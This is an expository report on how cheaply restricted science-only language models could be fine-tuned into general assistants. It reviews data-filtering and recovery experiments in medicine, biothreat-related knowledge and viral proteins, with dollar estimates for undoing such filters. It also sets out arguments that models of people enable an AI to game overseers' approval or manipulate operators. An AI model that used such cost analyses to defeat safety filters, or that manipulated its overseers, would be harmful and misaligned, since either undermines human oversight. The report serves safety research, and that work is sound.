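# Converting restricted scientific models into general assistants by fine-tuning

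## What a restricted scientific model lacks and how the cost of adding it is counted

A restricted scientific model is an AI model whose developer trains it only on technical material and leaves out writing about people as far as possible. Some AI safety researchers have proposed building powerful AI this way, reasoning that a system that knows little about people has little ability to deceive or manipulate them. A general assistant, by contrast, converses, follows everyday instructions and helps with tasks that involve people. Anyone who has a restricted model could turn it into a general assistant by training it further on the material its developer left out. How much safety the restriction provides therefore depends on how much that further training costs.

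No known experiment has fully converted a large science-only model into a general assistant. Researchers have removed one subject, such as medicine or a programming language, from a model's training data and measured how much training brings it back. These measurements are direct evidence about restoring a single subject, but only indirect evidence about a conversion, which has to add knowledge of most of ordinary life at once.

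### Weights, tokens and the two stages of training

A language model is a very large formula whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set by training. A program splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program then adjusts all the weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more likely. Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, repeats this over a large dataset, often hundreds of billions of tokens or more. The model picks up some grammar, facts and habits of reasoning because they all help to predict text.

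Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller body of data. It is usually called continued pretraining when the data are ordinary text in bulk and the aim is to add knowledge rather than change how the model answers. The training arithmetic is the same in every case, including for material the developer originally withheld. Data filtering removes selected material before pretraining so that the model cannot learn from it then, but anyone with a copy of the weights can resume training with that material put back.

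### The case for leaving people out

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, gave the main reasons for caution about systems that learn how people judge, prefer and behave. Their first concern is that such systems are harder to audit independently. Suppose an AI system designs a mass transit network and engineers inspect the plans. If the system models only transit, a design that looks good probably is good, because the system had no other way to make it look good. If it also models what the engineers approve of, it can optimize for approval directly, which makes their approval weaker evidence that the design is good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject. They concede that leaving out human models does not eliminate the problem, because engineers who repeatedly reject flawed designs and rework the system will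 also select for designs whose flaws they miss. But they expect this selection between versions of the system to be weaker than the pressure inside the system's own search.

They also worry about ordinary bugs. A faulty system that models human preferences in detail can fail in worse ways than one that models puzzles. In their toy example, a sign error makes a system pursue the reverse of its objective. Manipulation is another worry, since a system with a good psychological model of its operators can predict which mistakes they are likely to make. Two further arguments are more speculative. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and a system built to predict goal-seeking creatures might come to contain goal-seeking parts, though Kumar and Garrabrant think the latter adds little risk. They do not present these arguments as decisive, but they conclude that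 a project should settle early whether to model people at all, because half-measures are the worst option. That advice is harder to apply when fine-tuning takes few resources, since a later holder of the weights can reverse the decision.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned the idea into a plan called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The developer trains a model only on abstract technical problems and uses transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to check that it is not thinking about anything else. The model's ignorance of people makes it easier to inspect and worse at deception, but Hubinger did not expect the choice of data to be enough for safety. Even the best STEM system would probably have goals that put it at odds with people, and a model limited to technical matters could build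 other models without that limit.

Hubinger also doubts the plan's training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. Training competitiveness is whether a group with a reasonable lead could use the procedure without losing that lead. For STEM AI, this depends on how hard technical problems are for machine learning compared with, say, language. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would do the work people want advanced AI for, which Hubinger considers one of the plan's biggest problems. Protein folding or nanotechnology could partly make up for this by bringing larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI. But a STEM system could not help with alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, because its safety depends on its not thinking about people. It might even produce technology that makes advanced AI easier to build without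 making it safer.

Kumar and Garrabrant raise a similar worry about users, who describe tasks vaguely. It is hard to see how to turn a vague task into an exact one without something in the process that understands people. An obvious remedy for the owner of a restricted model is to teach the model about people after all.

### Three kinds of restricted model

Restricted scientific models can differ widely in how much they lack compared with a general assistant. A model trained on technical prose (papers, textbooks, manuals) already has grammar, a large vocabulary and the conventions of explanation and argument. It can parse an English request even when it lacks everyday concepts in the request, such as "landlord" or "birthday".

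A model trained on code or on formal proofs, which are written in a notation strict enough for a computer to check, has more to learn before it can work as an assistant. How much more depends on what the developer removes from the training data. Program files contain comments, documentation and error messages in ordinary language, and a model trained on them picks up some English. If the developer removes this text, the model sees only keywords, symbols and the names programmers chose. It should still be good at keeping track of long structures and following exact specifications, both of which an assistant needs.

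Models of non-language data are the furthest from a general assistant. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences, which are strings of letters that stand for amino acids. These models have no words and learn by filling in hidden letters rather than continuing a sequence, so turning one into an assistant would mean changing its vocabulary, training task and data. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) used models of chess moves and of molecules written as strings, alongside models of ordinary web text. Experiments on proteins, chess or molecules can show how a model regains a missing part of the kind of data it already knows, but they provide very little evidence about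 adding language to a model that has none.

Hubinger's phrase about abstract problems describes proofs and equations better than journal articles. A developer who wanted broad scientific ability would probably still train on the articles, since they contain most scientific knowledge. If so, the most useful restricted model would also be the closest to an assistant.

### What a conversion has to add

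The most visible missing ability is taking a turn in a conversation. A pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions, as on an exam sheet. An assistant has to answer the question and then stop.

The lack of everyday knowledge is a different and much larger deficit. Facts about cooking, rent, school terms, football and funerals can't be derived from one another or from thermodynamics. A model can generalise a habit of answering from examples on a few topics, but most facts have to be in its training data, or it has to look them up. A scaffold, meaning software around the model that supplies documents, tools, memory or other models, can do some of the looking up without changing the weights.

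A restricted scientific model also lacks the ability to predict people's beliefs and wishes, such as what the person asking already knows, what they meant by a loose request, and how they will take bad news. People leave most of what they want out of their instructions, so an assistant without this ability will often follow them too literally and annoy its user. Under the safety argument for restricting the model, this is also the most important ability to withhold. According to Kumar and Garrabrant, a system with accurate models of people is close to one that uses those models to manipulate them. A conversion that adds this ability therefore loses much of the safety that the restriction was meant to provide.

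A stable character is less obviously an ability, but users expect an assistant to keep the same manner and limits through a long conversation, even when someone pressures it to change them. A pretrained model instead imitates whatever kind of author the preceding text suggests, so its character changes with the text. The last ability is acting through tools, which includes searching, running programs, filling in forms and sending messages. A model trained on code may learn to use tools more easily because their commands follow strict formats, but deciding whether to send a message draws on the knowledge of people described above.

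A filter probably withholds some of these abilities more effectively than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that removing training data seems to limit harmful capabilities more effectively when the target is a broad domain of knowledge than when it is a narrower behaviour. If the same holds for harmless abilities, everyday knowledge should be the hardest of the five to restore and conversational form among the easiest. This is an extrapolation, and the report also notes that researchers do not yet fully understand how the contents of training data relate to the capabilities a model develops.

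### Traces of people in technical writing

Data that excludes writing about people still contains information about them, because people wrote the rest. Kumar and Garrabrant raise this objection to their own proposal. A transit system serves passengers, so even the statement of a transit problem describes human needs. More abstract tasks, such as puzzles, also carry information about whoever designed them, particularly if the designer tuned them to stand in for some human problem.

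Other technical material also contains traces of people. Mathematics textbooks have children sharing apples. Papers anticipate sceptical readers' objections, thank colleagues and explain to funders why a result matters. Technical work in clinical trials, ergonomics and traffic engineering deals with human behaviour. Program code includes login screens and date-of-birth fields. Formal proofs contain fewer traces, though someone still chose which theorems were worth proving.

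It is still unclear how much a model can learn from such fragments. Marosi and Antal tested this in an artificial setting, chess. They trained models only on games without check, an attack on the king that the player must answer at once, and then showed them the first check of an unfamiliar game. The models ranked the move actually played highest among the legal replies in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models trained normally on games with checks. Most of their judgement about which reply is best therefore came from games with no example of the situation. They learned the rule itself much less well. When a knight gave check, a small model trained without checks put only 57% of its probability on legal moves.

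Chess is a favourable setting for this because the same pieces move by the same rules whether or not the king is under attack, while physics and family life have less in common. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that a subject filtered from the training data is absent from the model. For a restricted scientific model, such traces weaken the proposal in two ways. The model contains more information about people than its developer intended, and anyone converting it has less to add.

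### From tokens to dollars

Training takes about six arithmetic operations for every parameter and every token, roughly two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections:

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Maiwald and colleagues convert this into money with two further assumptions. The first is that a training run achieves 34% of the peak speed of an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI processor that can in principle perform 989 trillion operations a second at the usual precision. This is cautious, as the developers of Meta's Llama 3 models measured 38–43%. At 34%, one H100 performs about 1.2 × 10^18 operations an hour. The second assumption is that renting an H100 costs 4 US dollars an hour. Together, these give a cost of **about 20 dollars per billion parameters per billion tokens**. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens therefore costs around 140 dollars,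 and training a 70-billion-parameter model on ten billion tokens costs around 14,000 dollars.

The hourly price used here is, if anything, high. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual H100 rental transactions stood at 2.74 dollars an hour and the median advertised rate was 3.53 dollars, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The formula can be checked against a real run. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered material related to biological threats out of a model's training data. They later fine-tuned a filtered model of 6.9 billion parameters on about 305 million tokens of such material to test whether this would undo the filtering. The formula gives a cost of 42 dollars for that fine-tuning. Maiwald and colleagues estimate about 50 dollars, based on the machine time that O'Brien and colleagues reported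 and a price for a newer chip.

The formula omits the operations that relate tokens to one another, which matter for long texts, and Maiwald and colleagues add a separate term for them. It covers one successful training run and leaves out failed attempts, testing, salaries, and the work of finding and preparing data. Training by trial and error takes more compute than the formula implies, because the model must first generate the text it learns from. Maiwald and colleagues point out that a suitable dataset may not always be available, and that some people who might want to undo a filter lack the skill to fine-tune a language model. For a conversion, ordinary writing is abundant, but good examples of an assistant at work take effort to produce or borrow.

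### Why the unit matters

The fine-tuning run by O'Brien and colleagues can seem large or small depending on the unit used to measure it. It lasted 10,000 steps, each an adjustment of the model's weights, and used 300 million tokens, which Marosi and Antal put at 0.055% of pretraining. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describes the filtered models as still resistant after those 10,000 steps. Maiwald and colleagues describe the same safeguard as one that less than 100 dollars would reverse. These descriptions differ partly over whether the run fully restored the lost ability, and partly because one measures the run in steps and the other in dollars.

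A percentage of training depends on which total is used as the denominator. Marosi and Antal trained a 7-billion-parameter model with most of the text about Rust, a programming language, filtered out, and then continued training on the full mixture of text. The model closed half of its gap in predicting Rust terms after 9.4 million tokens, which cost a little over one dollar in computation. That is 2.1% of the 450 million tokens that training from scratch needed to reach the same accuracy, but about 0.24% of the 3.9 billion tokens on which the model had trained in all. This partial repair used more than four times as large a share of pretraining as the fine-tuning run on biological threats, although it was about thirty times cheaper in dollars. The share was larger because the Rust model had been trained on far fewer tokens.

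Token counts have the opposite problem, since they leave out the size of the model. Training on a billion tokens costs 20 dollars for a model with a billion parameters and 20,000 dollars for one with a trillion, if every parameter is used for every token. Maiwald and colleagues report computation instead of tokens for this reason. Their 3-billion-parameter model needs 4.1 times as many operations per token as their 650-million-parameter one.

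Ratios can also mislead. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered medicine out of a series of models and found a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" on that subject in the largest. This measures how badly a model learns medicine while the filter is in place, not how much training it takes to convert the model afterward. Marosi and Antal note that fine-tuning on medical text amounting to less than 0.2% of the pretraining tokens brought Rathi and Radford's models back to the unfiltered level. *DETER* (2026) reports a training method that, in a model of roughly a billion parameters, makes a withheld medical domain take about 20 times as many tokens to restore as filtering does. That is 2.09 million tokens, which cost about four cents.

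Someone who has obtained the weights can use a cost in dollars to judge whether they can afford the conversion. A share of the pretraining cost is more useful to the developer, who has already paid for the original training and can compare the two costs. Guesses about models larger than any in the experiments are also usually based on this share, and they assume that it stays constant as models grow. Even a tiny share of a very large pretraining cost can be a substantial sum. For a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, 0.2% is about 60,000 dollars.

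### Usable and equal are different targets

Most experiments run until parity, when the filtered model matches an otherwise identical unfiltered one on some measure. Parity is easy to define and suits a scientific comparison, but somebody who wants a working assistant can usually stop sooner. In Marosi and Antal's Rust experiment, closing half the gap took 2.1% of the tokens that training from scratch needs to reach the same accuracy. Closing three quarters took 3.4%, and nine tenths took 13%. The number of tokens rises faster than these percentages do, because training from scratch also needs more tokens to reach a higher accuracy. This is probably because common patterns appear in almost any sample of the missing text, so the model learns them right away, while the last part of the gap consists of rare details that each need their own examples.

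When the goal is parity with an unfiltered twin, the target also rises with model size. Maiwald and colleagues had supposed that larger models might need fewer tokens to recover, because they improve faster with each step of fine-tuning. Larger models needed more, because their unfiltered twins were so much better that the gap to close was larger. A target set at a fixed level of skill would not have risen with model size.

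With small experimental models, the cost of reaching parity with the unfiltered model can understate the cost of a usable assistant, because the unfiltered model may itself be poor. Marosi and Antal's unfiltered model wrote Rust functions that compiled (were accepted as valid code) in 45% of attempts, so a filtered model that matched it would still be a bad programmer. With a large model whose unfiltered version would be excellent, the cost of parity is more likely to overstate the cost of a usable assistant.

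## Teaching a model to converse and follow instructions

Developers have more practice at teaching a model to converse than at adding anything else a restricted scientific model lacks, because every general assistant also starts as a pretrained model that hasn't been taught to converse. They usually do this in two rounds of fine-tuning. The first trains the model on example exchanges, and the second makes it more likely to give the kinds of answers people prefer.

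### The two usual rounds

The Swiss project Apertus published both rounds in detail. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, pretrained on 15 trillion tokens. For the first round, called supervised fine-tuning, the project collected about 4.2 million prompts with finished answers and trained the models to produce the answers. Special markers show where each message begins and ends. The models learn to output the end marker after an answer, so they stop and wait for the user.

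This round costs far less than pretraining. Even if every example filled the 4,096 tokens allowed, one pass through them with the larger model would cost about $24,000 at the rate given earlier, compared with $21 million for pretraining. Part of that cost goes to teaching things other than conversational form. More than a fifth of the examples are questions and answers based on Wikipedia, and others teach mathematics, programming and tool use. A typical chat dataset is therefore larger than it would need to be to teach conversational form alone.

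The second round, preference training, used about 450,000 prompts. For each one the team collected answers from Apertus itself and from five other models. A separate model, trained on 26 million comparisons between answers, scored most of them for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. About 73,000 of the prompts raised contested moral or political questions, and for these a language model rated the answers against a charter of 11 principles instead. The training method then gave each answer a rank between 0 and 1, according to how many of ten sample answers from Apertus it matched or beat. In the ideal case, training changes the probability of an answer like this:

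new probability = old probability × exp(rank ÷ β) ÷ Z

Here β controls how far the model may move from its starting point, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. High-ranked answers become more common and low-ranked ones rarer, but an answer the model could never have given stays impossible. In practice, the distinction between selecting answers and teaching new ones is less clear, because the multiplier can be large enough to make a very rare answer common. Many of the training answers also came from other models, so the model may learn some of their content as well as their style.

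### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Most of the debate about how much of this training a model needs goes back to 2023, when Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that chat training only teaches it which style and format to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis, where "alignment" means turning a pretrained model into an assistant. If they were right, a small set of good examples should be enough.

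They tested this on a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta, using exactly 1,000 examples. Three quarters came from online forums and the how-to site wikiHow, and they wrote most of the rest themselves. The set was about 750,000 tokens, so going through it 15 times, as they did, costs around 15 dollars in computation. Choosing and writing the examples cost more. Crowd workers then compared the model's answers with those of other assistants on 300 prompts. They rated the model's answers equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, then the leading model, and in 65% of comparisons with an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. These percentages include ties, so the model was some way from matching GPT-4. It did tend to beat a version of the same pretrained model tuned on 52,000 examples.

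The 1,000 examples were all single-turn, but the model could still hold a conversation over several turns, and adding 30 dialogues made it much better at this. The variety of examples mattered more than their quantity. A smaller model that Zhou and colleagues tuned on 2,000 answers to varied forum questions did better than one tuned on 2,000 wikiHow articles, which were just as well written but all answered the same kind of question.

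The hypothesis implies that teaching a restricted scientific model to converse costs a few dollars of computation, but that chat training can only bring out what the model learned in pretraining. Zhou and colleagues' model could give parenting advice because its pretraining data included a great deal of ordinary writing. Chat training could not bring out such advice from a model pretrained without that writing.

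### Later tests of the hypothesis

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to isolate the part of chat training that is only style. They took untuned Llama 2 models and trained only the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every possible next token, to copy the outputs of Meta's chat versions. This can change which words a model favours, but not the processing in earlier layers.

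The restyled models stopped giving unsafe or toxic answers on the tests used. They also recovered, on average, 58% of chat training's gain on school mathematics and 78% of its gain on truthfulness. Asked for the total of a bakery bill, the restyled model set out the steps neatly and got the price of each item right, but it added 204, 160 and 330 to make 894. Meta's chat version correctly got 694. Prompting an untuned model with a few examples did worse. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) had shown that this can draw out assistant-like answers without any training. When Chen and colleagues tried it on the smaller Llama 2 model, toxic answers disappeared but accuracy in mathematics rose only from 3.7% to 4.9%.

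More data also affects form and skill differently. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned models on increasing numbers of worked problems and sorted their mistakes by type. Formatting errors largely levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full set (7,500 examples for mathematics). Accuracy rose roughly as a power of the number of examples, so each tenfold increase in data multiplied accuracy by about the same factor. They concluded that the hypothesis was at best an oversimplification.

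Part of this disagreement is about words, since nobody had defined what it means for a model to know something "already". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the phrase with a length. They define the complexity of a task, at a chosen score, as the length of the shortest computer program that reaches that score. They then define it again for programs that can use a given model's weights:

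C(T, δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T

C(T, δ | θ) = the same, when the program can use a model with weights θ

The hypothesis is then that, for many useful tasks, the first number is large and the second is small. The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights, so different methods can be compared on one scale. No procedure can find the true minimum, so the measured lengths are upper limits.

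A program of only 4,358 bits, about as much information as a short paragraph, was enough to bring a 32-billion-parameter model to 72.2% on school mathematics. The untuned models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. Following exact instructions required longer programs, but a few megabytes brought every model to its best score. Pretraining was still essential. A 7-billion-parameter model with random weights never got above 26.6% on the instructions test, however long the program, while the pretrained version reached 68.5%.

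This partly reconciles the earlier results. A higher score requires a longer program, which fits Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that skill keeps improving with data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also found that retraining only the last layer gives longer and less accurate programs than other methods can produce. So the gains that Chen and colleagues could not recover may have been possible to add with a fairly short program, but not by retraining that layer alone.

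No one has made this measurement for a restricted scientific model. If the model was trained on technical prose, a very short program could probably get it to explain a proof in two sentences. Getting it to answer everyday questions would take a much longer program, and the length of that program would be a fair measure of how much the developer had withheld.

### Chat training for a model from 1930

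Models trained on the modern web may have learned what an assistant's answer looks like before fine-tuning, because the web is full of forums, help pages and, more recently, chatbot transcripts. Models trained only on old books and newspapers encounter little of this material. Researchers build them to study history or test forecasts without hindsight, but their work also shows how to teach conversation to a model whose training data contained no chats.

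The largest of these with published chat training is talkie-1930. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained it with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. At the usual rate that is about 68,000 dollars of computation. Scanned text made the training less efficient. In their experiments, raw machine transcriptions gave only 30% of the learning that human transcriptions gave for the same computation, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Even so, talkie did about as well on basic language and number tasks as a twin trained on web text. (A later section returns to the pair for their attempts at programming.)

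Ready-made chat examples would have brought in modern facts and manners, so the team built its own in three steps:

1. They took old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, dictionaries and encyclopedias, turned their contents into questions and answers, and fine-tuned the model on them.
2. They generated requests of different kinds, such as summarising a document or continuing a conversation, and had talkie answer them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, judged the answers, and training favoured the ones it preferred. On requests kept out of training, its average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.
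3. They fine-tuned talkie on selected conversations between it and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, to remove remaining rough edges.

Outsiders cannot work out what these steps cost. The talkie project's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed three models but no datasets in May 2026.

The team filtered the pretraining text with a program that looks for anachronistic phrases, but some later facts remained. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of the laws he signed. The 13-billion-parameter version has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Chat training also introduced modern style. After preference training, the smaller version answered in the numbered lists typical of web articles.

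*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested talkie before and after chat training, using questions built from 187 texts of the period 1831–1930. Talkie's score for writing passages or dialogue to fit a given period and speaker rose from 12.6 to 32.9. Its score on written answers to questions of knowledge and inference barely changed, from 20.3 to 22.6. The paper also measured how often the model gave the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. On the knowledge questions, this fell from 44.0% to 25.1%. Some of the fall may come from wording, because chat training makes chat-style answers more probable and the correct answers came from old books.

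In the other test, from *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) asked each model directly about historical events. They described an event and asked the model to explain it and give the year. For events before 1931, talkie got both right 2.9% of the time before chat training and 34.5% after. Most of those facts were presumably already in the model, which had not been answering the question, but the conversations with Claude may have supplied some of them.

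The finished model is good enough for short conversations with ordinary users. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people sessions of about 22 minutes with either talkie or a current OpenAI model. Before the session, people in both groups thought their contemporaries cared less about being good than people did a century ago. On average, talking to talkie removed this belief, while the modern model barely changed it. But most of the session was a structured guessing game. Yakura and colleagues limited free conversation partly because a model of talkie's size loses coherence in long exchanges.

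### A thousand examples or 288,000

Luo and colleagues' own model, TypewriterLM, allows a cleaner comparison of dataset sizes. It has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from no later than 1913. To keep modern language out of the chat training, they required every answer to come from an old document and to use only words found in that document, plus a short list of common words such as "the". Modern models helped write or select the questions, but not the answers.

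The smaller dataset is modeled on the one from 2023. It has 1,000 hand-checked question-and-answer pairs and 30 dialogues taken from sources such as catechisms, Dickens and parliamentary debates. For the larger dataset, the developers trained TypewriterLM to write a suitable question for a given answer, and kept the best 287,860 pairs. The model was trained on the small set for 15 passes and on the large set for one. Even if every example were the maximum length, computation would cost under $5 for the small set and about $85 for the large one, compared with roughly $20,000 for pretraining.

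Training on nearly 280 times as many examples made little difference on general requests. A language model compared each version's answers to 376 such requests with those of GPT-1900, a smaller historical model tuned on answers from a modern one. The version trained on the small set won 46.5% of the comparisons, and the version trained on the large set won 42.0%. The large set did help with exact instructions, where the small-set version was significantly worse than talkie on all four measures and the large-set version on only one. The large set also slightly improved the model's recall of events before its cutoff. The model fully answered 0.9% of the questions about these events before chat training, 3.6% after training on the small set and 6.2% after training on the large one.

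TypewriterLM also leaked facts from after its cutoff date, including that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918. Luo and colleagues traced this to a likely source, *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882 and whose later volumes had passed the date filter. Keeping only technical publications would not have removed the series, because it is one itself.

Both historical models were pretrained on novels, newspapers, criminal trials and debates, which are full of people, so chat training had to teach them little more than the form of a conversation. A restricted scientific model would lack this advantage, and the costs above don't include making up for it. Those costs are probably too high in another respect, because both teams went to great trouble to avoid modern chat data. Someone converting a scientific model would have no reason to avoid it, since the modern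 knowledge in it is part of what the model needs.

### Models trained on science and code

Two older models are closer in subject matter. Meta trained Galactica mainly on scientific papers and reference works and released it in 2022. The Georgia Tech Research Institute later fine-tuned the 30-billion-parameter version on Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions and answers, to make GALPACA. In 2023 Hugging Face turned StarCoder, a model of program code, into the chat model StarChat using public collections of general dialogues and instructions. Both projects added the chat format without special data. But both base models had already learned something about people, since Galactica's training data included encyclopedia articles and StarCoder's included discussions between programmers.

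### When good form hides missing knowledge

Meta took down Galactica's public demonstration after three days, when users showed that it produced confident but false scientific prose. Chat training can make this kind of failure harder to notice. Raghavendra and colleagues tuned one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model on the 1,000 general examples from 2023 and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The first copy solved 14.7% of a set of test problems, and the second solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, comparing their answers to the same problems, preferred the first copy's in 84.4% of cases and the second's in 0.24%. It evidently favored the style of a helpful assistant, even in a subject where answers can be checked.

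Answers to everyday questions are often harder to check. In *Introducing talkie* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison reports asking talkie for an SVG, a drawing written as computer code, of a pelican riding a bicycle. The model replied that such an SVG had been made in 1860, and that the idea came from pelicans fishing on horseback along the Rhine. The answer was grammatical and polite, but entirely invented. Readers who know what an SVG is can see that it is wrong, but a converted scientific model could write just as fluently about tenancy law or bereavement, where they might not notice the errors. A developer who judged the conversion by how the answers read would stop long before the model knew enough to help.

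## Restoring a subject that was removed from the training data

Chat training cannot supply facts that were missing from a model's original training data, so anyone converting a restricted scientific model also has to train it on the subjects its developer left out. Experiments that remove a single subject and then restore it show how much training one of those subjects might need. Most of the researchers were testing how well filtering protects a model against misuse, so they treat restoring the subject as a failure of the safeguard.

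### How the experiments work

A typical experiment starts with two models of the same size and design, one trained on a full dataset and the other on the same dataset with one subject filtered out. Both are trained on about the same number of tokens, so the filtered model may go through some of the remaining text twice. The researchers then train the filtered model further on the missing subject, test it at intervals, and measure how many tokens or how much computation it needs to match the unfiltered model.

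Without the unfiltered twin for comparison, the result would be hard to interpret, since a filtered model may answer medical questions badly after fine-tuning only because every model of its size does.

Most of the studies measure performance by loss, the model's average surprise at real text about the subject:

loss = −average of log(probability the model gave to the correct token)

A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero. Loss reveals small gaps, even in models too weak to pass an exam, but a lower loss does not guarantee more useful answers. Some of the studies therefore also tested their models on exam questions or practical prediction tasks.

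### Medicine

Rathi and Radford trained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, on educational web pages. They removed medical text and tried to keep the biology. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects because models this small have too little knowledge of those subjects to test.

The study compared two kinds of filter. A document filter drops every page that a classifier (a small model that sorts text) labels as medical. A token filter keeps the page but never trains the model to predict its medical words. In its strictest form, it also replaces those words with a blank marker so the model cannot read them. The document classifier labelled 18% of pages as medical, but about 77% of pages contained at least one medical token, so a document filter leaves passing mentions of medicine in the pages it keeps.

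To describe the damage, Rathi and Radford worked out how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly:

slowdown = computation spent on the filtered model ÷ computation an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

For the largest model, the document filter gave a slowdown of about 30, meaning that it had learned about as much medicine as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. The strictest token filter gave a slowdown of more than 7,000, but that figure is less certain. If the training data grew in step with model size, a 7,000th of the largest model's computation is less than even the smallest unfiltered model used, so the figure probably comes from extending a trend line beyond the measurements. Filtering still had a clear effect in practice. After further training on question-answering, the largest filtered models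 scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one chat-trained model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on medical research papers until the models reached parity. They compared the results with RMU, a method that scrambles a trained model's knowledge of a subject instead of keeping the subject out of the training data. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing the document filter took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, and undoing the strictest token filter took 13 times as many. The token filter therefore took about nine times as many tokens to undo as the document filter, although its slowdown was more than 200 times greater. The likely reason is that the slowdown reflects learning medicine from almost no medical text, while fine-tuning uses only medical text.

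The absolute amounts are small. If the largest model trained on about 36 billion tokens, which is usual for its size, Marosi and Antal's upper limit of 0.2% is 72 million tokens, and the computation to train on them costs less than three dollars.

Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could offer the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one, made by training the subject back into the filtered model instead of training a new one from scratch. They expect this to be reasonably efficient for the developer but still quite expensive for an attacker. But it takes the same amount of computation for both, so any advantage the developer has must come from its larger budget, its working training software and the withheld data it already has.

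### Knowledge related to biological threats

*Deep Ignorance* reports a much larger training run than the medical study, and later papers have described its outcome in conflicting ways. O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their models on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed 8–9% of the documents to keep out knowledge relevant to biological threats. They tested the models with exam questions about harmless knowledge closely related to the dangerous kind. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they also used a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version the filtered models scored no better than chance, and they showed no general loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

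O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing subject for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and the models resisted relearning it throughout. Protections added after pretraining had failed more than ten times sooner. The result shows how slowly the knowledge came back, but it doesn't show that the filtered models caught up with the unfiltered one.

Maiwald and colleagues estimate a cost of less than 100 dollars by assuming that this run recovered the lost performance, which the original result does not establish. The run cost about 50 dollars, and the people who carried it out reported that the filtered models withstood it. Recovering the lost performance might have taken slightly more training or a great deal more.

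The distinction may not matter much for security. O'Brien and colleagues say that 300 million tokens is not a very large amount of fine-tuning in absolute terms. Anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment, code and skill to run thousands, and the extra steps add little expense. The researchers expect the shortage to be of good text on the subject.

They also tried fine-tuning the filtered models on ordinary text that had nothing to do with biology. This left the models' scores on the missing subject unchanged, although it quickly undid the protections added after pretraining. General fine-tuning can apparently release knowledge that a model is holding back, as chat training does, but not create knowledge the model never had. (The filtered models could still use facts placed in front of them, a weakness that a later section takes up.)

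### Viral proteins and genomes

The most complete measurements of how much filtering harms a model come from protein models. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 315 billion tokens each. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, nearly 5% of the sequences. The filtered models became worse at predicting viral proteins and stayed about as good on the rest. The damage also grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, a filtered series improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered series at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

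They counted a model as recovered at the first test where it matched its twin. They tested only at intervals, so each cost is a range. The table converts their compute figures into dollars at the rate they use, and the last column estimates the tokens needed as a share of the pretraining tokens.

| Parameters | Cost to match the twin at filling in hidden letters | Cost to match it at predicting mutation effects | Share of pretraining tokens (hidden letters) |
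|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | $1–1.50 | under $0.50 | about 0.1% |
| 650 million | $14–15 | $2–4 | about 0.3% |
| 3 billion | $47–79 | $16–23 | 0.25–0.4% |

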